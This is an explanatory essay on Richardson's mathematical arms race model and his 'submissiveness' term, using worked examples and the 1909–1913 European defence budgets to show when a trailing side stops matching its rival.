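# Richardson's submissiveness term: when the weaker side in an arms race gives way

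## The linear arms race model and what it leaves out

Richardson's arms race model is a pair of differential equations that describe how two hostile states, or two alliances, arm in response to each other. The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) began developing it during the First World War, and most later mathematical work on arms races starts from it. In the best-known version, the equations are linear, so each side adds arms in proportion to what the other side holds, however far ahead the other side is. Richardson also published a less familiar version that corrects this with a "submissiveness" term, under which a side that falls far enough behind stops matching its rival and gives way. The question of whether real competitors behave this way arises for navies and nuclear arsenals, and lately also for the companies and governments competing to build the most capable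 AI.

Richardson was a Quaker and a pacifist who resigned from the Meteorological Office during the First World War to serve with an ambulance unit in France. *Lewis Fry Richardson* (Watson, 2026) recounts that he began to think there that a scientific understanding of war might help leaders avoid it. He wrote "Mathematical Psychology of War" in 1919, but it did not reach the public until 1935. The full theory, including the submissiveness equations, followed in 1939 as *Generalized Foreign Politics*, which Anatol Rapoport's encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry* places "on the very eve" of the next war. A year later Richardson turned down a chair in meteorology and retired early to study war full time. He found no publisher for the resulting books, so he issued *Arms and Insecurity* himself, on microfilm, in 1947 and 1949. In 1951 he put the submissiveness equations before a wider readership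 in a letter to *Nature*, *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* A printed edition of *Arms and Insecurity* appeared in 1960, seven years after his death and, according to *Richardson on war* (Körner, 2014), only with the help of a subsidy.

### The two equations

Let x and y stand for the arms of the two sides and t for time. Then

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The left-hand side of each line is the speed at which one side's arms are growing or shrinking, and the right-hand side adds up three influences on that speed. The defence coefficients k and l, both positive, set how fast a side arms per unit of its rival's arms. If k is 0.5 a year, every £100 million of arms the rival holds adds £50 million a year to a country's own build-up. The fatigue coefficients α and β, also positive, restrain arming because arms cost money and people complain about paying for them. The grievances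 g and h do not depend on either side's arms. A dissatisfied country has a positive grievance, which pushes it to arm even against a defenceless neighbour, and a contented country has a negative one.

The equations are clearly plausible for hostile neighbours. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points to Britain's rule before 1914 of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which is in effect a reaction function. He also points out that the symbols can be interpreted in different ways. Richardson read α as fatigue, but the same −αx would appear if a country were adjusting towards a target at a certain speed, or if its bureaucracy were slow. Richardson himself wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not offer them as an account of statecraft.

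An equilibrium is a pair of arms levels at which neither side changes. Setting both rates to zero gives two straight lines, which cross at a single point unless αβ happens to equal kl:

x₀ = (βg + kh) / (αβ − kl)

y₀ = (lg + αh) / (αβ − kl)

The equilibrium is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out, when αβ is greater than kl. Suppose the second side adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first side builds until its own fatigue balances the new threat, which takes k/α extra units. The second side responds to each of those with l/β units of its own, so a full round multiplies the original unit by kl/(αβ). If that ratio is below one, the responses shrink with each round and the two sides settle into a balance of power with constant spending. If it is above one, the responses grow and arms levels move further and further from the equilibrium.

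Grievances shift the equilibrium but do not affect whether it is stable. Two countries that are both content, with g and h negative, will still race if their defence coefficients are high enough that kl exceeds αβ and they start with enough arms. An observer who sees only the race will probably infer aggression. This result led Richardson to suspect that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness, in a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*.

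### Negative arms and the race of 1909–1913

When the equilibrium is unstable and both sides have grievances, the formulas give negative values for x₀ and y₀. The size of an army cannot be negative, so Richardson needed another meaning for x. In an earlier letter to *Nature*, *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938), he redefined it as threats minus cooperation, counting trade, travel and correspondence as cooperation. A negative x then means that cooperation outweighs threats. This definition also explains how an unstable system can move downward. Above a certain level of threat both sides arm without limit, but below it they both disarm, pass through zero and cooperate ever more closely. Because both sides move together, this differs from one side giving way.

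For his test Richardson used the defence budgets of two alliances, France with Russia and Germany with Austria-Hungary. He wrote x = U − U₀ and y = V − V₀, where U and V are the two alliances' budgets and U₀ and V₀ are their cooperation with each other, which he measured by exports and treated as constant. Since the alliances were of similar size he also assumed k = l and α = β. Adding the two equations then leaves one equation for the total:

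d(U + V)/dt = (k − α) × [(U + V) − C]

where C is the constant U₀ + V₀ − (g + h)/(k − α). If the model holds, a plot of the yearly increase in combined spending against the level of combined spending should be a straight line with slope k − α, and it should cross zero growth at C.

The budgets are in millions of pounds, grouped by alliance. The gap is the larger budget minus the smaller, and the relative gap is the gap divided by the total.

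| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 31.4 | 16% |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 34.0 | 17% |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 40.7 | 19% |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 51.3 | 21% |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 44.4 | 15% |

Five years of budgets give four yearly increases: £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. Plotted against the average total for each pair of years, they lie very nearly on a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. The slope is positive, so k exceeded α and, by the stability condition, the system was unstable. The line reaches zero growth at a total of about £195 million. Actual spending in 1909 was £199 million, £4 million above that level, and at that rate the excess doubles in a little under a year. Richardson interpreted the zero-growth total as the amount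 of arms spending that good will between the alliances could have offset. Strictly, it reflects good will minus grievances, since C combines the two and the plot cannot separate them.

Richardson himself distrusted the result. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes him as having been "incredulous about the marvelously good fit" since he first drew the diagram. He concluded that foreign politics in those years lay somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man". Rapoport considers the fit less than impressive, given so many free parameters and so few data points. Smith adds that exponential growth does not identify its cause, because two countries whose arms industries each push up spending at home, regardless of what the other country does, would produce the same curve. Later statistical work has found little support for stable equations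 of this kind. The fit is best taken as showing that the model can describe a real arms race, and it is weak evidence that the model's mechanism drove this one.

The fit is also limited as evidence about when a weaker side gives way. Richardson added the two sides together, and with equal coefficients this cancels the gap out of the equation, so his line would look the same whichever alliance was ahead. The relative gap between the European alliances also never went much above a fifth between 1909 and 1913, so the data do not show what happens when one side falls hopelessly behind.

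### Nobody is ever overawed

Richardson began the argument of his 1951 letter by observing that peacetime arms "are intended to overawe possible enemies". The linear equations leave out this effect. The trailing side's reaction to its rival is lx, where l is a positive constant, so the trailing side always arms faster when the leader has more arms.

Some made-up numbers show how odd this becomes. Suppose both defence coefficients are 1 a year, both fatigue coefficients are 0.27, which matches Richardson's difference of 0.73, and there are no grievances. One side has 90 units of arms and the other has 10. Under the equations, the trailing side builds 87 units a year, more than eight times its existing stock, while the leader cuts its arms by 14 a year because its rival is weak and its own arms are expensive. If the leader had 180 units, the trailing side would build about twice as fast. With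 y at zero, the second equation becomes dy/dt = lx + h, so even a beaten country with no arms starts to rearm unless it is contented enough to outweigh its fear, and it rearms faster the stronger the victor is.

Subtracting one equation from the other, again with equal coefficients, gives the rule for the gap:

d(x − y)/dt = −(k + α)(x − y) + (g − h)

The minus sign means that the gap always moves toward a fixed value, even if both arsenals keep growing. That value is zero if the two grievances are equal. Since k − α was 0.73 a year and α is positive, k + α must have been larger than 0.73, and any departure from the fixed value should have halved in under a year. When the coefficients differ, the ratio of the two arsenals in a runaway race still settles to a constant while both keep growing. The gap between the actual budgets widened for three years and then narrowed when German spending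 jumped in 1913, whereas the equal-coefficient equations would have it move in one direction throughout.

A natural suggestion is that countries respond to the difference between the two arsenals and care less about the rival's total. Richardson tried this too, and considered it a model of rivalry where the original pair was a model of fear:

dx/dt = K(y − x) − αx + g

dy/dt = L(x − y) − βy + h

K and L are positive and measure how strongly each side reacts to being behind. Collecting terms gives the original model again, with K and L as the defence coefficients and the fatigue coefficients increased to α + K and β + L. The stability condition becomes (α + K)(β + L) > KL. Multiplied out, the left side contains KL plus three other positive terms, so the condition always holds and a race can never start. This is because the leading side slows down as readily as the trailing side speeds up,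 and because the rivalry terms vanish when both sides have equal arms, leaving only fatigue and grievance. Richardson rejected the variant as inadequate because "arms races do occur", though he had no doubt that rivalry has some effect.

The rivalry variant makes a side's reaction depend on the gap, as a theory of being overawed seems to need, but with the wrong sign. The further behind a side is, the harder it tries, and it never gives up, however large the gap. In the submissiveness term of 1939, the reaction also depends on the gap but weakens as the rival pulls ahead.

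### What giving way can mean

What the submissiveness term could show depends on what "giving way" means, and the phrase covers several different things. A state may stop adding arms in response to its rival's. It may accept terms, for instance by ceding a province or signing a treaty it dislikes, perhaps with its army intact. Or it may surrender and put itself in the other side's hands. None of these implies the others. A government with an empty treasury can cancel its next battleships and still reject every demand, while another can sign a humiliating agreement to gain time and keep building warships.

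Richardson's variables are two quantities of arms, or of arms net of cooperation. The model has no variable for demands or for war. Richardson added the step from a runaway race to fighting as an interpretation from outside the mathematics, and Smith remarks that unlimited growth could in principle end in bankruptcy instead. The model also contains no decisions. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, lists Richardson models among those with "no choices", and accepting terms is a choice. Richardson called the motive he added "submission", but when the trailing side's arms stop rising or fall in the equations, that side submits only in the sense that it stops matching its rival. Explaining a concession, meaning a deliberate decision to stop competing or to accept the rival's terms, requires a different kind of theory.

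## How the submissiveness term works

Richardson's correction leaves fatigue and grievance alone and changes only how a side reacts to its rival. In the linear equations that reaction is ky for one side and lx for the other. He multiplied each by a factor that falls as the rival pulls ahead:

dx/dt = ky[1 − σ(y − x)] − αx + g

dy/dt = lx[1 − ρ(x − y)] − βy + h

The submissiveness coefficients σ and ρ are positive constants, one for each side. If both were zero, the equations would reduce to the linear ones. The reaction differs from that in the linear model only when one side is ahead, because at parity each bracket equals 1, however large σ and ρ are.

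The pair of equations first appeared in 1939 as equations 31 and 32 of *Generalized Foreign Politics*, and Richardson reprinted it in the 1951 letter. He began the letter by counting three great arms races, two of which had ended in the wars of 1914 and 1939 and one of which was still going on. Three cases are too few for statistics, so he turned to motives. If peacetime arms are meant to overawe, somebody must be capable of submitting. The same arms also provoke a possible enemy into defending itself, and the public grumbles about the cost. The coefficients are σ and ρ for submission, k and l for defence, and α and β for the grumbling. The grievances g and h represent feelings about the treaty situation.

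The equations name no nations, because Richardson supposed that the motives are common to mankind and that only their strength differs between nations. On this view, a country that never gives way has the same motive of submission as everyone else, but a very small σ. This makes the claim hard to refute, since any defiance can be explained after the fact by a smaller σ. A proper test would require estimating σ before the country faces a much stronger rival.

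The letter's title asks whether an arms race could end without fighting. Under the linear equations, a runaway race only accelerates. With the new term, it could also stop because one side no longer responds. Whether it does depends on how the two equations behave together, but it is easier to start with one side.

### One side's reaction as its rival grows

Hold a country's own arms x fixed and let its rival's arms y increase. The reaction is then

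ky[1 − σ(y − x)] = k(1 + σx)y − kσy²

The first part rises in proportion to y, because a stronger rival is more frightening. The second part falls with the square of y, because the country becomes less willing to respond to each unit of y as y grows. The first part has more effect when y is small, but the second outweighs it when y is large, so the curve rises and then falls in an arch.

This example uses the same made-up numbers as the earlier one for the linear model, with a defence coefficient of 1 a year, a fatigue coefficient of 0.27 a year and no grievance. Let σ be 0.02 and the country have 10 units of arms. Fatigue then lowers the growth of its arms by 2.7 units a year, whatever the rival does.

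| Rival's arms | Gap | Bracket | Reaction per year | Reaction in the linear model | Change in own arms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | +7.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 16 | 20 | +13.3 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.6 | 18 | 30 | +15.3 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.4 | 16 | 40 | +13.3 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.2 | 10 | 50 | +7.3 |
| 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 60 | −2.7 |
| 70 | 60 | −0.2 | −14 | 70 | −16.7 |
| 90 | 80 | −0.6 | −54 | 90 | −56.7 |

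At first the country behaves much as Richardson's linear model predicts and builds faster as its rival grows. The reaction peaks at 18 units a year when the rival has 30. After that the country still arms in response to its rival, but more slowly with each unit the rival adds. The reaction is zero when the rival has 60 and negative beyond that.

The reaction is zero when y = 0 and when y = x + 1/σ, and a parabola peaks halfway between its zeros, so the peak is at

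y = (x + 1/σ)/2

In the example, the reaction peaks when the rival has (10 + 50)/2, or 30, units. The peak comes after parity only if the country's own arms, x, are below 1/σ, which is 50 here. A country with 90 units reacts most strongly when its rival has 70. Its reaction is then 98 units a year, falling to 90 at parity and 80 if the rival reaches 100. So a heavily armed country starts to lose heart before its rival has caught up. Compared with parity, a rival's lead of 10 units weakens the reaction of a country with 90 units but strengthens that of a country with 10. This is hard to defend as psychology, because a country with 90 units has little reason to be more discouraged by a rival with 100 than a country with 10 is by a rival with twice its arms.

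### The gap that silences the reaction

The units of σ explain where the 50 comes from. The defence coefficient k is a rate per year, so ky is already an amount of arms per year, and the bracket must be a pure number. Since y − x is an amount of arms, σ must be measured *per unit of arms*. If the unit is £1 million, a σ of 0.02 means that each £1 million of the rival's lead removes 2% of the reaction the country would have had in the linear model, so a lead of £50 million removes all of it. In general, a lead of 1/σ units removes the whole reaction. Counting in thousands of pounds would make σ a thousand times smaller and 1/σ a thousand times larger, so the lead required would be the same sum of money.

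The defence coefficient k does not affect this gap. Doubling k doubles the height of the arch but does not move its peak or zeros. A very fearful country and a calm one with the same σ stop responding at the same gap, although the fearful one will have built much more by then.

The threshold 1/σ is a fixed amount of arms, so it does not grow with the arsenals. A gap of £50 million would have been a quarter of the two alliances' combined spending in 1909 but only about a sixth of it in 1913. Richardson's pre-war budgets give a rough lower limit on 1/σ for the trailing alliance. Germany and Austria-Hungary were £51.3 million behind in 1912 and £44.4 million behind in 1913, an average gap of about £48 million, and they raised their budgets by £28.6 million between those years. If 1/σ had been smaller than that average gap, their reaction to France and Russia would on average have been negative,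 and the entire increase would have had to come from grievance. So 1/σ was probably above about £48 million, if the equations describe these alliances at all. The budgets set no upper limit, because neither alliance ever fell far enough behind to stop building up its arms.

### Stopping the response and stopping the build-up

A country that no longer reacts to its rival may still be building, and a country that has stopped building may still be reacting. Its arms level off when dx/dt is zero, which happens at a gap of

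y − x = (1/σ) × [1 − (αx − g)/(ky)]

If fatigue is stronger than grievance (αx > g), this gap is smaller than 1/σ. The country in the table stops adding arms when its rival has about 57.7 units, a gap of 47.7, although it is still reacting slightly. (It also stops if the rival has fewer than about 2.3 units, but only because so weak a rival doesn't justify the expense.) With a grievance of 10 units a year, the same country keeps building until the gap is about 55.6, well past the point where the rival's strength begins to hold it back.

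At a gap of exactly 1/σ, the equation reduces to dx/dt = −αx + g, and the country behaves as if it had no rival. Submission here means ceasing to match a rival's arms. Dating it from the year when a navy or a budget stops growing would put it too early for a tired country and too late for a resentful one.

Past that gap, the rival's strength makes the country disarm. Against a leader with 90 units, the country in the table scraps arms at 57 units a year, whereas in the linear model it would build 87 a year. If the leader stayed at 90, the country's 10 units would be gone in about eight weeks, and x would then turn negative because the equation has no floor at zero. Under Richardson's 1938 definition of x as threats minus cooperation, a negative x would mean that a frightened country starts cooperating with the one it fears. But in the 1951 letter x and y stand for "war-like preparations",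 and a negative quantity of those has no obvious meaning. Anyone using the equations in this range has to add a floor or return to the older definition. The disarming also speeds up without limit as the leader's arms grow, which is about as implausible as the limitless defiance in the linear model.

The term corrects the linear model's odd treatment of beaten countries. A country with no arms and no grievance now changes its arms at the rate ky(1 − σy), so it rearms if the victor has less than 1/σ and stays disarmed if the victor has more. But the submission lasts only as long as the gap does, because the reaction depends only on current arms. If the leader in the example cut its arsenal from 90 units to 40 while the trailing side still had its 10, the trailing side's reaction would jump from −54 to +16 a year, and it would begin arming again.

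### The leader speeds up

The same bracket applies to the side that is ahead. For a leader with arms x, the difference y − x is negative, so the bracket equals 1 + σ(x − y), which is greater than 1. The leader therefore reacts more strongly to its rival than it would at parity.

In the linear model, the leader with 90 units facing a rival with 10 cut its arms by about 14 units a year. With the same σ of 0.02, the bracket is 2.6, so the leader's reaction rises from 10 units a year to 26. That exceeds its fatigue of 24.3, and the leader adds 1.7 units a year even though its rival is much weaker. Being ahead adds kσy(x − y) to the leader's yearly arming. This extra is zero when the rival has no arms or as many as the leader, and largest when the rival has half as many. Against a rival with 45 units, this leader would build an extra 40.5 a year.

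Richardson probably did not mean to claim this. None of the three motives he listed in the letter concerns the stronger side's confidence, and he named the coefficient after what the weaker side does. The acceleration looks like a by-product of the algebra. He needed a factor that equals 1 at parity and falls as the rival pulls ahead. The simplest choice is a straight line, which must rise above 1 when the rival is behind. A smooth curve that slopes downward at parity would also be above 1 just on the leader's side. Only a curve with a kink at parity, or one that is flat there, could weaken the trailing side's response without strengthening the leader's. Later versions of the term differ on this point.

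The by-product could still be true of some rivalries. A government that sees its rival weakening may decide that one more effort will settle the matter, or it may equally relax, as the leader does in Richardson's rivalry variant. Technology could also produce the same acceleration. Smith reports an argument by the economists Brito and Intriligator that new military technologies bring increasing returns to scale, so the dominant side becomes more dominant in its chosen technology. The leader would then pull away because of cost and productivity, whatever its mood. This gives the others a reason to turn to different methods, such as terrorist attacks. A trailing side that stops matching its rival's weapons may therefore be competing in some other way, which a model with a single quantity of arms for each side cannot show.

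### Why submissiveness is not fatigue

Fatigue and submissiveness can both hold a trailing country back, but submissiveness depends on the rival's lead, whereas fatigue would restrain even a country with no enemies.

Multiplying out the bracket shows how differently they work:

dx/dt = ky − kσy² + kσxy − αx + g

The term −kσy² represents the discouraging effect of the rival's strength. The term kσxy represents the encouraging effect of a country's own arms, which narrow the gap. These arms also slow further building because they are expensive. The encouragement outweighs the expense once y is above α/(kσ), which is 13.5 units in the example. A country facing a rival stronger than that builds faster when it has more arms of its own.

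This gives a way to tell fatigue from submissiveness. Suppose two countries each have 10 units and face a rival with 57.7, and neither is building. One has stopped purely from fatigue (σ = 0), which requires a fatigue coefficient of about 5.8 a year. The other is the submissive country in the table, whose fatigue coefficient is only 0.27.

If the leader adds one more unit, the tired country starts building again, at 1 unit a year, because it has more to fear. The submissive country starts to disarm, at about 1.1 units a year. If the leader scraps a unit instead, the tired country starts to disarm and the submissive one starts to build.

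Now suppose the leader does nothing and an ally gives each country one unit of arms. The tired country cannot afford to keep it and begins reducing its stock at 5.8 units a year. The submissive country starts building at about 0.9 units a year because it is no longer so far behind.

Cheaper weapons would also affect the two countries differently. If the fatigue coefficient fell by half, the tired country would build about 29 units a year and the submissive one between 1 and 2. A submissive country more than 50 units behind and without a grievance would not resume its build-up even if weapons were free.

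Real governments are usually both tired of arming and afraid of their rivals, and either could make a military budget level off. Much better evidence is how the trailing side responds to the next change in the leader's arms, or to a gift from an ally. If it stops building up its arms but starts again when its rival's arms grow, it has not submitted in Richardson's sense.

### The objection that nations are not machines

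The mathematician Anatol Rapoport, who helped bring Richardson's unpublished manuscripts into print, had a more basic worry about equations of this kind. In *Lewis F. Richardson's mathematical theory of war* (1957), he called the outlook behind them "determinism" and grouped Richardson's methods with those of Volterra and Lotka, whose equations describe populations of predators and prey. Rapoport's encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry* adds that ultimatums, territorial ambitions and alliances have no explicit role in the theory, and compares the equations to those for physical or chemical systems.

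In his lecture *Three Modes of Conflict*, Rapoport (1978) distinguished a fight, in which opponents act out of fear and hatred and try to hurt or scare each other, from a game, in which each player works out the consequences of a move. Richardson's arms races are fights in this sense. Submission fits too, because it happens when one side succeeds in scaring the other. But rulers and generals see themselves as players in a game. Rapoport thought the truth lay in between, with large impersonal forces creating the conditions for war and rulers' decisions setting it off. He also did not assume that more calculation would lead to better results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, so two players who both reason correctly betray each other and end up worse off than if neither had.

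Richardson had answered much of this before Rapoport wrote. His remark that the equations describe people who "did not stop to think" was part of a warning that the process is not inevitable and continues only because people have not yet made enough intellectual and moral effort to control it. In an imaginary dialogue, he had a critic complain that the theory ignores a leader who plans aggression like a chess player. He admitted the omission, but replied that popular instinct and tradition partly control a leader's moves, as if springs connected the chessmen to heavy weights beyond the board. In the 1951 letter, he argued that large groups behave more regularly than individuals, so treating them as deterministic is instructive as long as everyone remembers that it is a caricature.

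This is a reasonable defence of the term ky, because fear of a neighbour's army can spread through a population and push up spending without anyone planning it. The defence is less convincing for the submissiveness term. To give way, a government usually has to do something definite, such as cancelling a programme, and somebody has to argue for it against colleagues who disagree. People in that position have probably stopped to think. A constant σ also means that leaders cannot change how easily their country is overawed, for instance by finding an ally or convincing the public that the rival is weaker than it looks.

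Equations that don't model decisions can still summarise their results. Smith notes that Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type in 1975 from the best strategies for each side in a nuclear war. The arch-shaped reaction could have a similar origin. A government that spends heavily while it has a chance of catching up, and cuts back as that chance disappears, would produce much the same curve as a frightened one, so the two could not be told apart from their arms budgets alone.

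## When an equal race tips into dominance

The examples so far held one side's arms fixed and varied the other's. In a race both sides' arms change, and which side falls behind depends on how the race unfolds. Richardson's two equations, taken together with the same coefficients for both sides, show when nearly equal sides stay level and when one pulls away. This report's calculation starts from his equations but does not follow his own analysis.

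### The total and the gap

With identical coefficients the pair becomes

dx/dt = ky[1 − σ(y − x)] − αx + g

dy/dt = kx[1 − σ(x − y)] − αy + g

Let s = x + y be the total and d = y − x the gap, which is positive when the second side leads. When the two equations are added, the submissiveness terms come to −kσy(y − x) − kσx(x − y), or −kσd². When the first is subtracted from the second, they come to kσ(x + y)(y − x), or kσsd. So

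ds/dt = (k − α)s − kσd² + 2g

dd/dt = d[kσs − (k + α)]

Researchers have long split the linear model in this way, but Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera complained in *Complete Solution to Richardson's Arms Race Equations* (1975) that empirical work usually tested only the equation for the total and ignored the one for the difference. In the linear model, that omission matters little if the question is whether a race will run away. In the model with submissiveness, the equation for the difference shows which side submits.

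The term −kσd² means that inequality between the two sides slows the growth of their total. When one side leads by d, the trailing side's reaction falls by kσd for each unit the leader holds, and the leader's reaction rises by kσd for each unit the trailing side holds. The leader holds more, so the fall is larger than the rise.

### A threshold in total arms

In the gap equation, everything depends on the sign of the square bracket. The bracket is zero when

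s = (k + α)/(kσ) = (1 + α/k)/σ

A gap of any size closes below that total and widens above it, so two sides with nearly identical arsenals can be growing apart while two very unequal ones are converging.

Submissiveness can tip an equal race into dominance, even though it is supposed to be a response to being far behind. With the earlier made-up coefficients (k = 1, α = 0.27, σ = 0.02, no grievance), the threshold for this is a combined total of 63.5 units. If both sides hold 20 units and one acquires an extra unit, its alarmed rival builds 0.58 units a year faster than before, while the new leader builds only 0.13 faster, so the gap closes. If both hold 50 instead, the rival builds very slightly slower than before, because discouragement slightly outweighs alarm at this size. The leader builds 0.73 units a year faster, because each unit of lead strengthens its reaction to a large rival arsenal,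 so the gap grows.

About half the tipping comes from the leader's acceleration, a doubtful by-product of Richardson's linear bracket. If the term left the leader's reaction unchanged, the total would have to be higher before small gaps began to widen. The tipping also depends on the total because Richardson measures the lead in absolute arms. A threshold in the relative gap would not depend on the total in this way.

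If the two sides are exactly equal, d is zero and stays zero. Neither side submits, however large σ is, and the total obeys the same linear equation that Richardson fitted to the budgets of 1909–13. But equality is unstable above the threshold. If the total keeps growing, it eventually passes the threshold, and any small lead that exists by then starts to widen.

The side that is ahead also stays ahead. The gap can shrink towards zero but cannot cross it, because its rate of change is zero there. Some other models of competition do not have this restriction. Satur (2026), in *From oscillations to symmetry breaking in a two-dimensional piecewise-smooth dynamical system*, studies two players who each spread themselves over two positions and interact only where each is strongest. An outside resource sets how intensely they interact. Below a critical level of the resource, the players exchange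 the lead forever. Above it, an arbitrarily small initial advantage grows into a permanent hierarchy. Satur proves that both patterns survive small disturbances, and uses numerical experiments to support the claim that they also attract distant starting points. This threshold resembles Richardson's, but its critical quantity is fixed from outside, whereas in Richardson's equations the competitors push themselves over the threshold by arming.

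The budgets of 1909–13 allow a small test of the symmetrical version, in which both sides have identical coefficients and grievances. As total spending rose, the gap between the alliances grew by 8% in 1910, 20% in 1911 and 26% in 1912. The gap equation predicts this acceleration above the threshold. In 1913, however, the total rose by a fifth and the gap shrank by 13%. This cannot happen in the symmetrical version, because once the gap starts to widen, it must keep widening as long as the total rises. Four annual changes are weak evidence, but the symmetrical version does not fit the only race for which Richardson's method looked impressive.

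The threshold also suggests a use for arms control. A ceiling on combined arms below (k + α)/(kσ) would let each side keep some weapons while ensuring that accidental leads faded. Smith reports a related idea from Brito and Intriligator, that where technology produces several equilibria, an agreement might move two rivals from one with high arms levels to one with low levels.

### A restrained rivalry that settles unequally

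When k is less than α, fatigue is stronger than fear and arms levels don't grow without limit. Take α = 1, k = 0.6 and a grievance of 0.8 on each side. At parity the total, s, settles where 0.4s = 1.6, so s = 4 and each side holds 2 units. This is the ordinary balance of power from the linear model.

Whether the equal balance lasts depends on σ. The threshold for the total s is 1.6/(0.6σ), which falls to 4, the total at the balance, when σ reaches 0.667. For smaller σ, the balance lies below the threshold and small gaps close. Once σ exceeds 0.667, the balance still exists, but a slight lead upsets it and the two sides drift to unequal levels. Setting the bracket in the gap equation to zero gives s at those levels, and solving the total equation then gives the gap d.

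| σ | Leader | Trailing side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.12 | 1.69 | 3.81 |
| 0.8 | 2.04 | 1.29 | 3.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.86 | 2.67 |
| 2.0 | 1.14 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

(At 0.5 the two columns are equal and nobody leads.)

At σ = 1 the sides settle near 1.80 and 0.86. One holds about twice as much as the other, but neither has disarmed, and both hold less than they would in the equal balance. The trailing side is 0.94 units behind, just short of the gap of 1/σ, or 1 unit, at which its reaction to the other side's arms would vanish. That reaction now supports only about 0.06 of its 0.86 units. The rest comes from its grievance, meaning its reasons for arming that don't depend on what the other side has.

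The total and the gap approach these levels in a fading oscillation. If the total is a little too high, the gap widens. The wider gap then lowers the total below the threshold, the gap narrows, and the total recovers. At σ = 1, each swing takes about eight years, and the swings halve in size every three and a half years.

Very high submissiveness (σ of 3.33 or more) can disarm the trailing side completely, while the leader holds 0.8 units. The leader stays at that level because its grievance balances its fatigue, and 0.8 units are enough to keep such a submissive rival from arming despite the rival's own grievance.

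This restrained case is the most believable outcome of the equations. Many neighbouring countries live for decades with unequal forces and no arms race. The equations can produce this outcome from a small past lead alone, even when the two sides are equal in wealth and character. This does not show that submissiveness explains the real cases, because differences in size usually provide a simpler explanation.

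### A runaway race

Richardson's test gave a k − α of about 0.73 a year, so the case with k greater than α is closer to his own subject. This example uses k = 0.9, α = 0.2 and no grievances. If one unit of arms is 1/σ, the lead at which the weaker country stops reacting to its rival's arms, σ drops out of the arithmetic and the threshold is a total of 1.22 units across both countries.

An unequal equilibrium exists here too, with the leader holding 1.10 units and the trailing side 0.12, or about 90% and 10% of the total. With no grievances, the relative gap at this point is √[(k − α)/(k + α)], which doesn't depend on σ. The equilibrium is unstable, so two countries would never settle there. The same cycle of widening gap and falling total occurs as in the restrained case, but k − α is now positive, so any deviation in the total reinforces itself. Close to the equilibrium, each cycle takes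 about 5.3 years and leaves the two sides roughly six times further from it.

These equations have no closed loop for an outward spiral to wind onto, so the rivalry cannot swell and subside forever. The proof follows a patch of possible states, all with the same side ahead, and weights each part of the patch by 1/d. As the states move, the weighted area grows at exactly k − α, or 0.7 a year. The states inside a closed loop would stay inside it, so their weighted area would be constant, which is possible only if k equals α.

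The sides also can't keep growing together, because the gap starts to grow faster than exponentially while the total grows at most exponentially. Every race that begins with both sides armed ends with the trailing side at zero, unless it starts at perfect parity or at the equilibrium. The following race starts with a total of one unit, split 51 to 49.

| Years | Leader | Trailing side | Trailing side's share |
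|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 49% |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 49% |
| 2 | 2.08 | 1.97 | 49% |
| 2.5 | 3.14 | 2.57 | 45% |
| 2.8 | 4.40 | 2.18 | 33% |
| 2.9 | 4.93 | 1.37 | 22% |
| 3.0 | 5.13 | 0 | 0% |

The race would look even for two years, although total arms pass the threshold after about three and a half months. The trailing side's arms peak at about 2.6 units and are gone less than five months later. Procurement contracts alone would keep a real army or navy from disappearing that fast. The timing comes from the limitless disarming that the term produces at large gaps, so the useful result is the order of events, in which the trailing side's share stays flat for a long time and then collapses.

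Starting closer to parity delays the collapse surprisingly little. The next table compares three races that all start with a total of one unit.

| Starting split | Highest combined arms | Years until the trailing side has none | Leader's arms at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 51 to 49 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 50.1 to 49.9 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

In this model, cutting the initial lead to a tenth of its size delays the point at which the trailing side gives way by about four months. Both sides build much larger arsenals before then.

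### After the trailing side has disarmed

What happens next depends on how a negative quantity of arms is interpreted. Smith lists whether x and y should have to stay positive as one of the questions the linear model leaves open. The question hardly matters in a stable linear race with positive grievances, but here it arises in every runaway race with a leader.

If arms cannot fall below zero, the trailing side stops at zero. The leader then has no rival arms to react to, so its arsenal shrinks through fatigue alone, following dy/dt = −αy. Once it falls below 1/σ, the trailing side starts arming again. From 2/σ, this takes ln 2/0.2, or about 3.5 years. In the race that began at 51 to 49, where the leader ends with 5.13 units, it takes about eight years.

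The leader's strength deters its rival from arming, but the leader then has no reason to stay strong. Submission therefore only postpones the rearmament that starts at once in the linear model.

Rearmament starts slowly, with the trailing side at zero and the leader at one unit. That total is below the threshold of 1.22, so the gap narrows at first. The leader's arms fall to about 0.86 units before the rival's growing stock makes them rise again. Over the next three years or so, the trailing side climbs to nearly half a unit. By then the total is well past the threshold and the gap is widening again. About four years after rearmament began, the trailing side is back at zero and the leader has 1.7 units. The leader's stock takes another 2.6 years to decay to one unit, and then the sequence repeats exactly. The floor at zero therefore creates a closed cycle, which the equations lack without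 it. The cycle lasts about 6.7 years, and the same side is ahead every time.

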